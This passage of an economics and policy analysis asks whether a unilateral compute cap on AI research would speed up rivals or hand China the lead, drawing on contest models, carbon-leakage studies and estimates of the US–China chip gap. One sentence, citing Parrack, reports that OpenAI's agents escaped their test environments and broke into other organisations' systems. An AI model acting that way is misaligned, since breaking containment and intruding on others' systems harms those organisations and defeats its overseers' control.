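When one of Gan's labs holds back, each rival's chance of winning rises from a third towards a half. As in the lottery contest, this makes extra speed more valuable. But the higher chance of winning also gives each rival more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to be careful.

Whether rivals speed up or slow down depends on the size of the prize, Π, relative to the rest of a lab's value, *B*. With *N* equal labs, a small cut by one makes the others slow down if Π/*B* is greater than *N*(*N* − 2) and speed up if it is smaller. The threshold is 3 for three labs, 8 for four and 15 for five, so rivals are more likely to speed up when there are more labs.

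Gan's baseline has three labs and a ratio of exactly 3, so when one lab makes a very small cut, its rivals do not react. They slow down only when the cut is larger. The ratio is an assumption, because Gan's choice of how hard the labs race fixes only the combined effect of the size of the prize and the value of a head start. He has to set one of these to work out the other. With a slightly smaller prize, a small cut by one lab would make its rivals speed up.

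A very large cut could still slow rivals down. Gan's formula implies that if one lab practically withdraws, the other two speed up only if the prize is worth less than *B*. If the prize is worth between one and three times *B*, mild restraint speeds rivals up but near-total restraint slows them down. This resembles the lottery contest, where foreign effort rises and then falls as the cap tightens.

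The model probably underestimates how much rivals could react over time. Because each lab keeps the same research share throughout, a rival cannot speed up later if it sees the restrained lab fall behind, or rush at the end, when a small lead might matter most.

### From rival labs to rival countries

Gan's model includes three domestic labs and no foreign rivals. Treating the restrained lab as a country with a cap, and the other two as foreign firms, is therefore an inference and not one of Gan's results.

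Applying Gan's model to foreign firms under a national cap is a large step. Gan's labs start level and agree about the danger, whereas a foreign lab may start behind. A foreign firm that saw no risk of catastrophe would have no reason to slow down, however much it stood to win. A national cap would also bind several labs at once, which changes the odds more than restraint by one lab.

A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), includes a foreign program that begins six months behind the leader. Gan assumes that this follower always races at full speed, so the paper shows how a follower's progress can change while its effort stays the same, but not whether a cap would make it try harder.

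The follower advances by doing its own research and by absorbing the leader's work. Absorbing the leader's work closes about 11 per cent of the capability gap each month and, at the start, supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to absorb and must rely on its own slower research, so it takes 12 months to close a gap that the leader opened in six.

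Gan derives the 81 per cent figure, rather than measuring it, from the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time, both taken from the AI Futures Project. In a simpler version of the model with the same catch-up time, a four-month lead would give 94 per cent and an eight-month lead would give 58 per cent.

The AI Futures Project expects American restraint to slow China because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil (use to train their own models) and less advanced algorithms to steal. So a cap could make foreign firms spend more and still progress more slowly. A government that watched only foreign spending on compute might conclude that its cap had backfired even though it had slowed foreign research.

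That slowdown has limits, because once the follower catches up, it has nothing left to copy and moves at the speed of its own research. In Gan's companion model, the 0.06 per cent research share that works well among domestic labs lets the follower overtake the home labs after about 13.6 months. If the home labs must stay ahead, the best constant research share for global survival is about 2.5 per cent. The chance of catastrophe is then 57 per cent, and more than half of that risk comes from the foreign program.

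### What emission cuts suggest

Climate economists have studied a similar problem for decades, asking how much of one country's emissions cut other countries cancel. *Global environmental problems* (Hoel, 1991) models two countries harmed by the same pollutant. *Unilateral actions* (Brandt, 2003) sets out a version in which each country benefits from the total reduction but pays only for its own. Each extra tonne of reduction does less good than the one before, so when one country cuts more, the other gains less from further cuts and cuts less.

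The size of this response depends on how quickly the costs and benefits change. Suppose the cost of cutting another tonne rises three times as fast as the benefit falls. If one country cuts an extra 100 tonnes, the other then cuts 25 tonnes less, an offset of 25 per cent. According to Brandt, Hoel found that a unilateral cut at best lowers total emissions by less than the cut itself, and at worst might raise them. Hoel doubted that environmental groups should press their governments to act alone. (Brandt's own model allows for a better outcome, in which the cut shows other countries that cutting is cheap.)

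Firms in a lottery contest respond to each other because they are competing for a prize, whereas each country in Hoel's model does less to reduce the harm because the other has already reduced it. This free-riding does not arise in Gan's model. If one lab becomes safer, every other lab is more likely to survive to enjoy the benefits of speed, but it also has more to lose by causing a catastrophe itself, and the two effects cancel exactly. Hoel's model would fit AI better if the harm came from many smaller accidents that added up like pollution.

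In climate policy, economists call the offset carbon leakage and measure it as the rise in emissions elsewhere as a share of the cut at home. Branger and Quirion's meta-analysis of 25 studies found a typical range of 5 to 25 per cent, with a mean of 14 per cent. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed a different set of 25 modelling studies and found a mean of 27 per cent, with estimates from −8 to 90 per cent.

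The 23 per cent offset in the lottery example happens to be close to these averages, but that isn't evidence for it, because a different cap or a second foreign firm would have given a different number. The climate figures also come mostly from simulations. Studies of actual carbon markets have found some leakage, including investment that moved away from regulated areas in Europe and China, but their findings on trade in goods are mixed.

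Chen and colleagues report that covering another 10 per cent of global emissions lowers the estimated leakage rate by about 4.7 percentage points. One study in their review found that leakage through lost competitiveness would fall from 28 to 3 per cent if China joined the European Union's effort. Which countries stay outside a cap may therefore matter as much as how many do, and an AI cap that left out the main rival would be very different from one that left out one small lab.

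The causes of carbon leakage also have rough parallels in AI, though some might slow foreign labs rather than speed them up. Carbon rules raise costs, so regulated firms lose customers to foreign competitors. A limit on research might at first help home firms win customers, because they would have more chips free to serve them and could cut prices. Foreign labs would then have less revenue to spend on research, and would gain customers only later, if their models became better than the home firms' models.

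Carbon rules can also make fossil fuels cheaper abroad by reducing demand at home. If a compute cap led home firms to buy fewer chips, foreign firms might similarly pay less for theirs, unless export controls kept them from buying. A rule that limited only the share of compute used for research would lower chip prices less, since home firms could still use new chips to serve customers.

Carbon leakage can even be negative, because clean technology developed under carbon rules may spread and reduce emissions elsewhere. AI safety methods could spread the same way if home labs published them. That would make foreign labs safer without necessarily slowing them down.

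An offset of a given size is more worrying in AI than in climate policy. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so a country that cuts 100 tonnes and causes 23 more abroad still reduces global emissions by 77 tonnes. In the lottery example, a cap with the same offset also lowers the home country's chance of winning from 75 to 55 per cent. Most of that drop comes from the cap itself. If the foreign firm kept its effort at 0.1875, the home country's chance would still fall to about 62 per cent.

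## When does a country gain by capping its own firms alone?

In the lottery contest, a binding cap always lowers the home country's chance of winning. The country can still gain, because its firms spend less and the race becomes less dangerous. Whether it does depends on the number of firms on each side, how much a victory is worth to the state beyond what the winning firm earns, and how much harm each unit of effort does.

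### Adding up the state's gains and losses

Suppose *n* equal home firms and one foreign firm compete for a private prize worth 1. If a home firm wins, its state also gains a national prize worth *G*. The state loses *L* for every unit of effort that any firm makes, at home or abroad, because faster research raises the risk of a catastrophe. If *L* is 0.75, research that costs a firm $1 billion does the country $750 million of expected harm. *L* is net of the public benefits of faster research, so it could be negative. The firms ignore both *G* and *L* when choosing their effort.

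If *p* is the home country's chance of winning, the state's payoff is:

(1 + *G*)*p* − *X* − *L*(*X* + *Y*)

This is the expected value of both prizes, minus what the home firms spend, minus the expected harm from everyone's effort.

As before, the foreign firm's best response makes the home country's chance of winning equal to √*X*. Total effort, *X* + *Y*, is also √*X*, so the state's payoff simplifies to:

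(1 + *G* − *L*)√*X* − *X*

Extra home effort costs 1 per unit and raises the chance of winning, √*X*, at a rate of 1/(2√*X*). The state does best when the gain from extra effort equals its cost, so it would choose √*X* = (1 + *G* − *L*)/2.

Without a cap, all *n* + 1 firms win equally often, so the home country wins with probability *n*/(*n* + 1). A cap can only lower that figure. It pays if the state would choose a lower one, that is, if (1 + *G* − *L*)/2 is less than *n*/(*n* + 1), or:

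*G* − *L* < (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1)

The right-hand side is 0 for one home firm, 1/3 for two and 1/2 for three, and approaches 1 as the number grows. A single home firm has no domestic rival to waste money competing against, so the country gains from capping it only if the harm per unit of effort exceeds the national prize. With more home firms, a cap also curbs their spending against each other. But if *G* exceeds *L* by the full value of the private prize, the country gains from no cap, however many home firms it has.

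The table works through three cases with three home firms.

| National prize, *G* | Harm per unit, *L* | Best cap per home firm | Home chance of winning | State's payoff without a cap | State's payoff with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.083 | 50% | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | None | 75% | 0.9375 | – |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.130 | 62.5% | 0.375 | 0.391 |

When *G* and *L* are both zero, the state cares only about its firms' joint profit. The best cap is then the one that brought the two sides level in the earlier example. Each home firm wins less often but earns more, because its spending falls by more than its expected prize money. The foreign firm gains the most, with its profit rising from 0.0625 to 0.25.

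If the national prize is as large as the private one and there is no harm to weigh against it, the state would prefer its firms to spend more than they do. Instead of capping them, it might subsidise them until the foreign firm gave up.

Adding harm of 0.75 makes a mild cap worthwhile again, but it raises the state's payoff by only about 4 per cent while cutting home effort by about 31 per cent. A cap of 0.083, the best choice when *G* and *L* are zero, would leave the state exactly as well off as no cap, and any tighter cap would leave it worse off. The government lacks the good estimates of the national prize and the danger that it would need to gain from a cap in this position.

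### More foreign firms, or a foreign firm that cannot expand

With *m* equal foreign firms instead of one, the same steps give a different condition for a cap to pay:

*mG* − *L* < (*n* − *m*)/(*n* + *m*)

A state that cares only about profits now gains from a cap only when home firms outnumber foreign ones. With three home firms and two foreign ones, a cap would raise the home firms' joint profit only from 0.12 to 0.125. The mild cap in the table, with *G* at 1 and *L* at 0.75, would no longer benefit the state, and no cap would unless harm exceeded 1.8 per unit of effort.

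Additional foreign firms matter this much because they offset more of the home firms' reduction in effort. When the state gives up 10 percentage points of the chance of winning, total effort falls by 0.10 if there is one foreign firm but by only 0.05 if there are two. The state therefore gains half as much safety for the same sacrifice.

Frontier AI has many developers but only two leading countries. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. In 2025, the index was about 490 among organisations that produce frontier models, equivalent to about 20 equal developers. Among countries it exceeded 5,000, equivalent to roughly two equal countries. If the two countries had the same number of equal firms, the right-hand side of the condition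 would be zero, and a cap would benefit the country imposing it only if the harm from a unit of effort exceeded the national prize multiplied by the number of foreign firms. That would be hard to satisfy, though counting every developer that has produced a frontier model probably overstates how many could win.

A cap is worthwhile in more cases if the foreign firm cannot get more compute. Suppose there is only one foreign firm and its effort stays at the original level. Capping *n* home firms then benefits the home country whenever *G* is less than *n* − 1 + *nL*. With three home firms and no danger, the limit on the national prize rises from 0.5 to 2. When *G* is 1 and *L* is 0, a cap was not worthwhile before, but the best policy is now to limit each home firm's effort to about 0.14. This lowers the home country's chance of winning only from 75 to 69 per cent. A government deciding whether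 to adopt a cap may therefore learn more from studying its rival's chip supply than from trying again to estimate the value of national victory.

### What trade economists found

Trade economists studied a similar problem in the 1980s, when governments were considering whether to subsidise industries such as aircraft and semiconductors. In *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy*, Spencer and Brander (1983) modelled one home firm and one foreign firm that invest in research to lower their costs and then compete for customers abroad. A research subsidy commits the home firm to expand, so the foreign firm produces less, and the home firm's profit rises by more than the subsidy costs taxpayers. But the foreign government has the same incentive, and if both subsidise, the two countries together end up worse off.

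The case for a subsidy weakens when there are several home firms, as Dixit (1984) showed in *International Trade Policy for Oligopolistic Industries*. Each firm expands partly by taking sales from other home firms, so together they may already be selling more than would maximise their total profit. With one foreign firm, identical costs across firms and linear demand, the government should subsidise a single home firm, leave two alone and tax three or more. The cut-off is lower in the lottery contest, where a state that cares only about profits should leave one home firm alone and restrain two or more.

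*Optimal Trade and Industrial Policy under Oligopoly* (Eaton and Grossman, 1986) separates two reasons for a government to intervene. The first is to influence foreign firms, which can favour either a subsidy or a tax. If firms choose how much to produce, a subsidy usually helps a single home firm by leading its foreign rival to produce less. If they choose prices, a tax is better, because it raises the home firm's price and encourages the foreign firm to raise its own. The second reason is to stop home firms from undercutting each other, which always favours restraint.

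A compute cap curbs wasteful rivalry among a country's own firms, as a tax on several competing exporters would, but it gives up the advantage that Spencer and Brander's subsidy was meant to secure. Which effect is larger depends on how foreign firms respond, and the trade models have no general answer to that.

The standard results may also change if a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets* (2026) reviews research in which such network effects change or reverse the best trade policy. AI could have network effects if developers build more tools for the most popular models, or if companies learn from their users. A temporary lead would then attract customers who are slow to leave, so a cap would hurt the country more than the lottery formula implies.

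### If the danger does not rise in a straight line

In the formula, every unit of effort does the same harm. But the last units might do more harm than the first, for example if companies can study weaker models safely but lose control of the strongest ones.

When *G* is 1 and *L* is 0.75, total harm at full speed is 0.5625. If that total stays the same but harm rises with the square of total effort, the best cap tightens from 0.130 to 0.083 per home firm. This cap raises the state's payoff from 0.375 to 0.5, a gain eight times as large as in the original case. The home country's chance of winning falls to 50 per cent, but the effort it gives up was the most dangerous part.

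If harm begins at a sharp threshold, a cap that is too loose can leave the country worse off than no cap. Suppose the same harm of 0.5625 occurs in full if total effort exceeds 0.6 and not at all otherwise, while the foreign firm responds as before. A cap of 0.12 per home firm brings total effort down to 0.6 and raises the state's payoff to 0.84. A looser cap that brought total effort down only to 0.65 would leave the payoff at about 0.32, lower than with no cap, because the home firms would give up part of their lead without preventing the harm.

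If the line were below about 0.21, getting under it would lower the home country's chance of winning so much that the state would do better without a cap. So believing that racing is extremely dangerous is not enough to justify a unilateral cap. The cap must also be able to bring worldwide effort down to a safe level.

Nobody knows where the threshold for catastrophe would be. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, analysed a contest in which an unsafe activity threatens every player's survival if it crosses an unknown threshold. In equilibrium, all players choose the same level of activity, even if winning is worth more to some than to others, and the range of possible levels depends only on the most reckless player. Going from one competitor to two creates the danger, but adding more makes the players less reckless, unlike in most problems of shared harm.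 This suggests that a government should ask whether the most reckless developer is one of its own, because restraining several careful home firms may achieve little if that developer is abroad.

### When home firms also fight each other

In the lottery contest, a home firm uses the same effort against home and foreign rivals, so more home firms make the country more likely to win. Rivalry at home makes the country less likely to win if the firms must spend separately on fighting each other. Economists study such cases with nested contests, in which groups compete for a prize and the members of each group also compete among themselves.

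*Group competition for rents* (Katz and Tokatlidu, 1996) models groups that compete for a prize without agreeing in advance how their members will divide it. Every member benefits if the group wins, so each is tempted to let the others do the work. Each also knows that the members will later use up part of the prize by fighting over it.

The order of the two contests strongly affects who wins. *On the Relative Sequencing of Internal and External Rent-Seeking Contests* (Dasgupta and Gupta, 2024) compares several orders, including cases where a divided group faces a single opponent. The table applies the paper's formulas to three home firms and one foreign firm competing for a prize worth 1.

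| Order of the contests | Home chance of winning | Total spending | Home firms' joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One contest among all four firms | 75% | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| Home firms choose a champion, which then faces the foreign firm | 50% | 0.67 | 0.083 |
| Both struggles at once | 25% | 0.42 | 0.021 |
| Home firms face the foreign firm, then fight over the prize | 10% | 0.17 | 0.023 |

If the three home firms face the foreign firm before they fight each other, each expects to gain only 1/9 of the prize from a victory, because the later fight would consume two thirds of it and leave them to share the rest. The foreign firm would keep the whole prize, so it spends nine times as much as the home firms combined. If both contests happen at once, a victory over the foreign firm gives each home firm a one-third chance of keeping the whole prize, and the foreign firm spends only three times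 as much as they do. If the home firms fight each other first, the winner would keep the whole prize after beating the foreign firm, so it spends as much as the foreign firm does.

This weakness can seem beneficial if the effort is wasteful. Wärneryd (1997), in *Distributional Conflict and Jurisdictional Organization*, studied regions that compete for government money and found that a hierarchy of contests uses up less effort than a single contest among everyone. With two groups of three, Dasgupta and Gupta's formulas put total spending at 72 per cent of the prize when the groups compete first, compared with 83 per cent in a single contest. But both groups are equally divided in this example, so neither gains an advantage from the other's weakness. A divided home country facing a united foreign rival is in a much worse position.

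Home firms may put little effort into beating a foreign firm because they expect to use up most of the prize's value competing with each other afterwards, even if neither is leaving the work to the other. Konrad's *Bidding in hierarchies* (2003) found that the comparison between a single contest and a hierarchy depends on how much the contestants differ within and between groups. For example, suppose that in the earlier all-pay auction, two home firms that value the prize at 2 and 1 must beat a foreign firm before holding their own auction for it. The leader expects a profit of 1 from that second auction and the follower expects nothing, so only the leader has a reason to fight the foreign firm. If the follower valued the prize at 1.9, the leader's expected profit would be only 0.1, so it would have little reason to fight.

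A domestic cap that makes the home firms more equal could therefore weaken the country abroad, even if the cap does not apply to the contest with the foreign firm. The 0.45 cap from the earlier example reduces the leader's expected profit from the home auction to 0.55. Against a foreign firm that values victory at 1, the leader's chance of winning an uncapped all-pay auction then falls from 50 to about 28 per cent.

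Münster (2004), in *Simultaneous inter- and intra-group conflicts*, modeled people who divide a fixed amount of time among production, fighting members of their own group and fighting other groups. Everyone's production goes into a common pot. The groups fight over shares of it, and the members of each group fight over how to divide the group's share.

In a basic case with two groups of three, each member spends two thirds of the time on infighting, one sixth on fighting the other group and one sixth on production. If a rule divides half of each group's share equally among its members, they fight only over the other half. Infighting then falls to half of their time, while fighting the other group and production each rise to a quarter. Reducing conflict within a group therefore makes it more aggressive toward the other group. Conversely, members fight each other less when the contest between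 groups becomes more important.

These links disappear when Münster's contestants pay for effort with money instead of drawing on a fixed amount of time. Both versions could apply to AI. A developer with a fixed number of chips this year must take some from one use to expand another, but over several years it can buy more. Münster also found that Wärneryd's result depends mainly on timing. If the two struggles happen at once and effort is equally decisive in both, dividing people into groups does not change total spending.

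AI research is closer to the single contest, because a better model helps a company against both home and foreign rivals. The nested models apply better to spending that only moves the prize between home firms, such as lawsuits, poaching each other's researchers, or lobbying for the same government contract. A cap on research compute would not limit this spending and could free money for it. If such infighting were the main source of waste, a government would do better to restrain it and leave research uncapped.

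Internal rivalry does not always ruin a group, either. Konrad and Morath studied two allies with secret budgets that they cannot save for later in *Collective Action and Intra-group Conflict with Fixed Budgets* (2021). Together the allies must spend a required amount to win a prize, which then goes to the one with more left over. Suppose each budget is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and the required amount is 0.25. In one equilibrium, an ally pays the whole amount whenever its budget is at least 0.5, so the pair wins 75 per cent of the time even though each would like the other to pay.

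In Niou and Zeigler's model in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, rivalry between allies makes them commit more resources and leave less of the work to each other, which improves their chance of success. In experiments, Ke, Konrad and Morath's *Brothers in Arms* found that allies left far less of the work to each other than self-interest would suggest, even though they could not communicate and did not play together repeatedly. This solidarity could vanish as soon as they had beaten the common enemy. The 10 and 25 per cent chances in the table therefore probably underestimate how hard rival home firms would work against a foreign one.

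### When only the best firm counts

The state's formula adds up its firms' efforts. Münster shows that this assumes moving a unit of effort from one member of a group to another never changes the group's chance of winning. That is reasonable for AI if companies try different ideas and any of them could make the decisive discovery. It is less reasonable if success depends on one enormous training run, because two companies with half a cluster each could not do what one company with the whole cluster could.

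Suppose two home firms make efforts of 0.3 and 0.1 against a foreign firm's 0.2. A cap of 0.2 lowers the leader's effort to 0.2, and the follower, seeing a better chance of winning, raises its own to 0.2. Total home effort is still 0.4, so if efforts add up, the home country's chance of winning stays at 67 per cent. If only the best home firm counts, levelling the two firms cuts that chance from 60 to 50 per cent. The all-pay auction is the extreme case, because the firm with the highest effort wins with certainty.

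This also changes the number of home firms to put in the state's formula. If only one of three home firms has a real chance of winning, *n* is effectively 1, and the threshold for *G* − *L* falls from 1/2 to 0. With a national prize of 1 and harm of 0.75, the mild cap that benefited the country with three equal home firms would no longer do so.

A country's weaker AI firms may still do dangerous research, so the state could gain by restraining only them. A cap set at the same level for every firm instead restricts the largest developer first. Before adopting such a cap, a government would need to know whether its smaller labs were serious competitors or were mainly adding to the danger.

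### Published models of AI competition

No published model appears to place a national compute cap inside a contest among both firms and states. The threshold above is a consequence of the lottery formula, and no separate study has tested it. Several related models cover parts of the problem:

- *AI Sovereignty* (2026) maps causes and effects within and between two rival nations. It suggests that an arms race might follow if governments focus on their relative AI power, but the model is qualitative, so it cannot show how tight a cap should be.
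- *AI regulation* treats the choice of AI rules as a game among jurisdictions. It predicts a mixture of fragmented rules and occasional bursts of cooperation. Some countries might accept lower-quality AI overall in exchange for an advantage over others.
- Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, model users, developers and regulators. In their basic version, a regulator always does better by not paying for enforcement, however severe the punishment for unsafe developers.

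The result from Alalawi and colleagues suggests that officials may need their own reasons to enforce a cap, even one that benefits the country. The state's formula leaves this out because it assumes that a government will enforce any such cap. In the model, officials can have such reasons when they are rewarded for catching unsafe developers or when users trust AI only if its regulators have a good reputation.

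*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents the model of firms most relevant to a compute cap. In it, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

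If the industry's total resources stay the same but more firms share them, the firms put a larger fraction into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. *L* in the state's formula would therefore depend on the number of firms. A country with many competing labs would gain more from restraint than the formula implies, even without counting the money the labs waste on outspending each other.

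Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the number of firms is below a critical level, each firm expects to benefit from achieving AGI. Above that level, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, quotes Dziuda as explaining that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so the firm may as well try to win. Companies in this position might welcome a rule that slowed all of them.

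Competition can delay AI releases as well as hasten them. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantages of being first can lead companies to release AI too early, but that a company may also wait to learn from its rivals' experiments. A cap could reduce both the rush to release and the number of experiments that rivals can learn from.

The critical number of firms also determines whether limiting resources makes AGI safer. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also lower the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives, because the firms can do more safety work. A limit on all compute could then delay AGI but make it more dangerous. Above the critical number, extra resources make AGI more dangerous, so a limit would both delay AGI and make it safer.

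The model's prediction about how competitors respond is more encouraging. According to UChicago Harris, if one company credibly commits to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too. If foreign firms reacted to a national cap in the same way, total effort would fall by more than the home firms' reduction. A cap could then benefit the country even if the national prize were larger than the lottery formula allows. However, foreign firms would have to believe the commitment and share the fear of catastrophe.

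## Would a US cap hand the lead to China?

Critics of a slowdown expect Chinese developers to continue at full speed and take the lead. Whether they could take it depends on how far ahead American labs are, how many chips each side can use, and how much Chinese labs learn from American ones.

### The argument at its strongest

In *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) considers falling behind in AI far more dangerous than falling behind in the nuclear arms race. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have caught up by building more of them. Thiessen cites Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who argues that a country that loses the lead in AI might never regain it, because the country in front would use better AI to build its next models.

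Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives a fuller case for staying ahead, though it argues for tighter export controls and does not discuss a US cap. It cites Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks on its own, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against critical American infrastructure.

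Anthropic also expects an advantage in chips to compound. More chips allow more experiments, experiments produce better algorithms, and better models help design their successors.

Anthropic argues that a narrow US lead is itself dangerous, which is its most awkward point for people who want a cap for safety reasons. If Chinese labs caught up, American companies would feel more pressure to skip safety tests, and the US government would be more reluctant to regulate those companies. The government might therefore repeal a cap that eliminated the lead.

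People who accept all this can still favour pacing, as Anthropic's chief executive does. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) explains their reasoning, which is that the United States can accept slowing its own labs only if it slows China's as well.

The claim that a cap alone would give China the lead assumes that the US lead is small, that Chinese labs have the means to take advantage of the cap, and that the United States could not regain the lead.

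### How many months ahead?

The US lead seems small. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan put China's best models "several months or more" behind. The AI Futures Project estimated the lead at four to eight months in August, and Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, put it at six to nine months in November.

A single release can make the gap look even smaller. Cain (2026), in *China has subverted the AI race*, reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third on a leading capability index when it came out in July, behind two American systems. Anthropic had released Fable 5, briefly the world's most capable model, only five weeks earlier. But a ranking does not show how long ago American labs reached Kimi's level, and comparisons of released models omit whatever either side has not released.

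Larsen and Dean expect their 15 per cent cap to cause a year's delay, which is longer than even the Hoover estimate of the US lead. If Chinese labs made all their progress independently and at the American pace, they would overtake US labs.

The AI Futures Project doubts that Chinese labs could keep up their current pace alone, so it expects China to need about a year to catch up even if American labs stopped completely. Given an American lead of four to eight months, that estimate implies that Chinese labs on their own would move at between one third and two thirds of the American pace. Catching up with capped American labs would take longer than a year, because they would still be advancing. The one-year estimate is the group's judgement, and it offers no calculation to support it.

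A cap might also delay US labs less than it seems to. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) points out that OpenAI has lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Its agents had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. A lab that worked more slowly and had fewer such accidents might not fall far behind. But those losses are well short of a year, and a compute limit does not by itself keep an agent inside its test environment.

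### How many chips?

Parrack's main argument is that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, a more durable advantage than its few months' lead in research. Other estimates of the compute gap differ widely. The table includes figures from CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a think-tank paper on export controls; Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*; and David Feith, who cites estimates by IFP.

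| Source | What it compares | United States to China |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Number of AI chips, projected for the end of 2025 | 3 to 1 |
| Hoover Institution | National compute capacity, November 2026 | 7 to 1 |
| Parrack | National AI compute, October 2026 | 9 to 1 |
| Astral Codex Ten | Total operations per second | 10 to 1 |
| Feith | Power of AI chips produced in 2026, with only Huawei on the Chinese side | 43 to 1 or more |
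| Parrack | One leading lab in each country | 3.5 to 1 |

CSIS gets the lowest national ratio because it counts chips without adjusting for their power. Its totals are 14.3 million for the United States and 4.6 million for China. If the average American chip were three times as powerful as the average Chinese one, the ratio in computing power would be about nine to one. But the Chinese total leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, so the true gap could be smaller than that. The CSIS figures are also projected deliveries under export rules that kept changing, not counts of installed chips.

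Feith's figures cover only one year's production. IFP estimated that in 2026 the United States would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips, and Huawei the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000. China's existing stock is much larger than Huawei's output suggests because many of its chips are foreign. More than half of China's chips in CSIS's projection are versions modified for the Chinese market, such as Nvidia's H20. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that leading Chinese developers have never used mainly domestic chips.

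The gap could therefore grow or shrink considerably, depending on how many foreign chips China can still use. Rhodium Group compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. If the US government strictly enforces its export controls, the ratio reaches 12 to 1 in 2027. By 2030 it is 17 to 1 if Chinese chip production grows slowly and 5 to 1 if it grows quickly. If the government instead lets Chinese firms rent American chips through American cloud companies, the ratio peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027 and falls to 5 to 1 or 3 to 1 by 2030.

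Parrack's lower figure for individual labs is consistent with a national ratio of nine to one if American compute is spread over more companies. For both to be right, the leading American lab's share of US compute must be about two fifths as large as the leading Chinese lab's share of Chinese compute. This greater concentration in China may also help explain why Chinese models are so close behind despite the chip shortage. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), export controls affect individual training runs less than they affect an entire ecosystem. A country short of chips can still give its best lab enough for one large run, but this leaves fewer for other labs and customers.

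### What the chips are worth in research speed

Research speeds up less than proportionally with the number of chips, partly because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab's 3.5-fold advantage makes its research about 1.9 times as fast, provided both labs have equally good AI. That is close to the square root of 3.5, and Gan also assumes a square-root relationship.

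These figures roughly show how tight a cap could be before American research became slower than Chinese research. Suppose both labs would otherwise put 64 per cent of their compute into capability research, as in Larsen and Dean's illustrative accounts. A cap of about 18 per cent on the American lab would leave it with as much research compute as its Chinese rival. A 15 per cent cap would leave it with 82 per cent as much, and it would work about 9 per cent more slowly. If the Chinese lab put only half of its compute into research, the American lab would be slightly faster even under the 15 per cent cap.

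A 15 per cent cap is therefore near the break-even point, and the American lab would begin with a lead of several months. A 5 per cent cap, the research share in one of the AI Futures Project's options, would make the American lab only about half as fast as its rival. The 15 per cent cap would have the same effect if the compute gap between the labs shrank by two thirds. The national gap would shrink that much if it fell from ninefold to threefold, the figure in Rhodium Group's lowest scenario. A cap that was workable for the United States in 2027 might therefore be too tight in 2030.

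Compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run. If American and Chinese models were equally good, Parrack argues, the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers, including several defending against each Chinese AI attacker. If China put half of its compute into research and the United States matched only that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for everything else. This assumes that American labs only need to match China's research compute between them. If three American labs each matched it, the ratio would still be 15 to 1.

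A limit on research would increase this advantage by freeing chips for other work. But nine copies of a weaker model may not be able to do what one copy of a stronger model can. Anthropic considers the quality of a country's models more important than how widely the country uses them, but thinks China could still gain an overall advantage by adopting slightly weaker models faster. The argument from numbers is most convincing if the cap leaves the two countries roughly level, and it weakens the further China pulls ahead.

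### What Chinese labs take from American ones

To distil a model, a lab sends it many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The lab does not need the original model's code or weights (the numbers that training produces). Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this despite restrictions on access. It cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" the labs depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher who said distillation saves them from investing in their own data.

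Anthropic has a commercial interest here, since it sells the models that others distil. But the essay *America First*, written after the release of Kimi K3, also calls it very plausible that pacing American AI would slow open models elsewhere too. It relies on a rough estimate by the independent researcher Gavin Leech of how much various factors contributed to the Chinese models' success, and says that Leech may not be very confident in the estimate.

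A cap on research compute would only gradually reduce what Chinese labs gain from distillation, because it does not affect models already on the market. It might even make those models easier to distil if companies use the chips it frees to serve more customers.

Labs can also copy algorithms from published papers or steal them. A thief who obtains a model's weights has the whole model, so a lead of six months or two years would disappear immediately. Parrack and the AI Futures Project both think that American labs are far from secure enough to stop a hostile state. If theft is likely, a slower lab with good security could keep a larger lead than a faster one without it. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks that slowing research while rushing to improve security might increase the American lead at superhuman levels of capability. A cap would give companies time to improve security but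 would not require them to do so.

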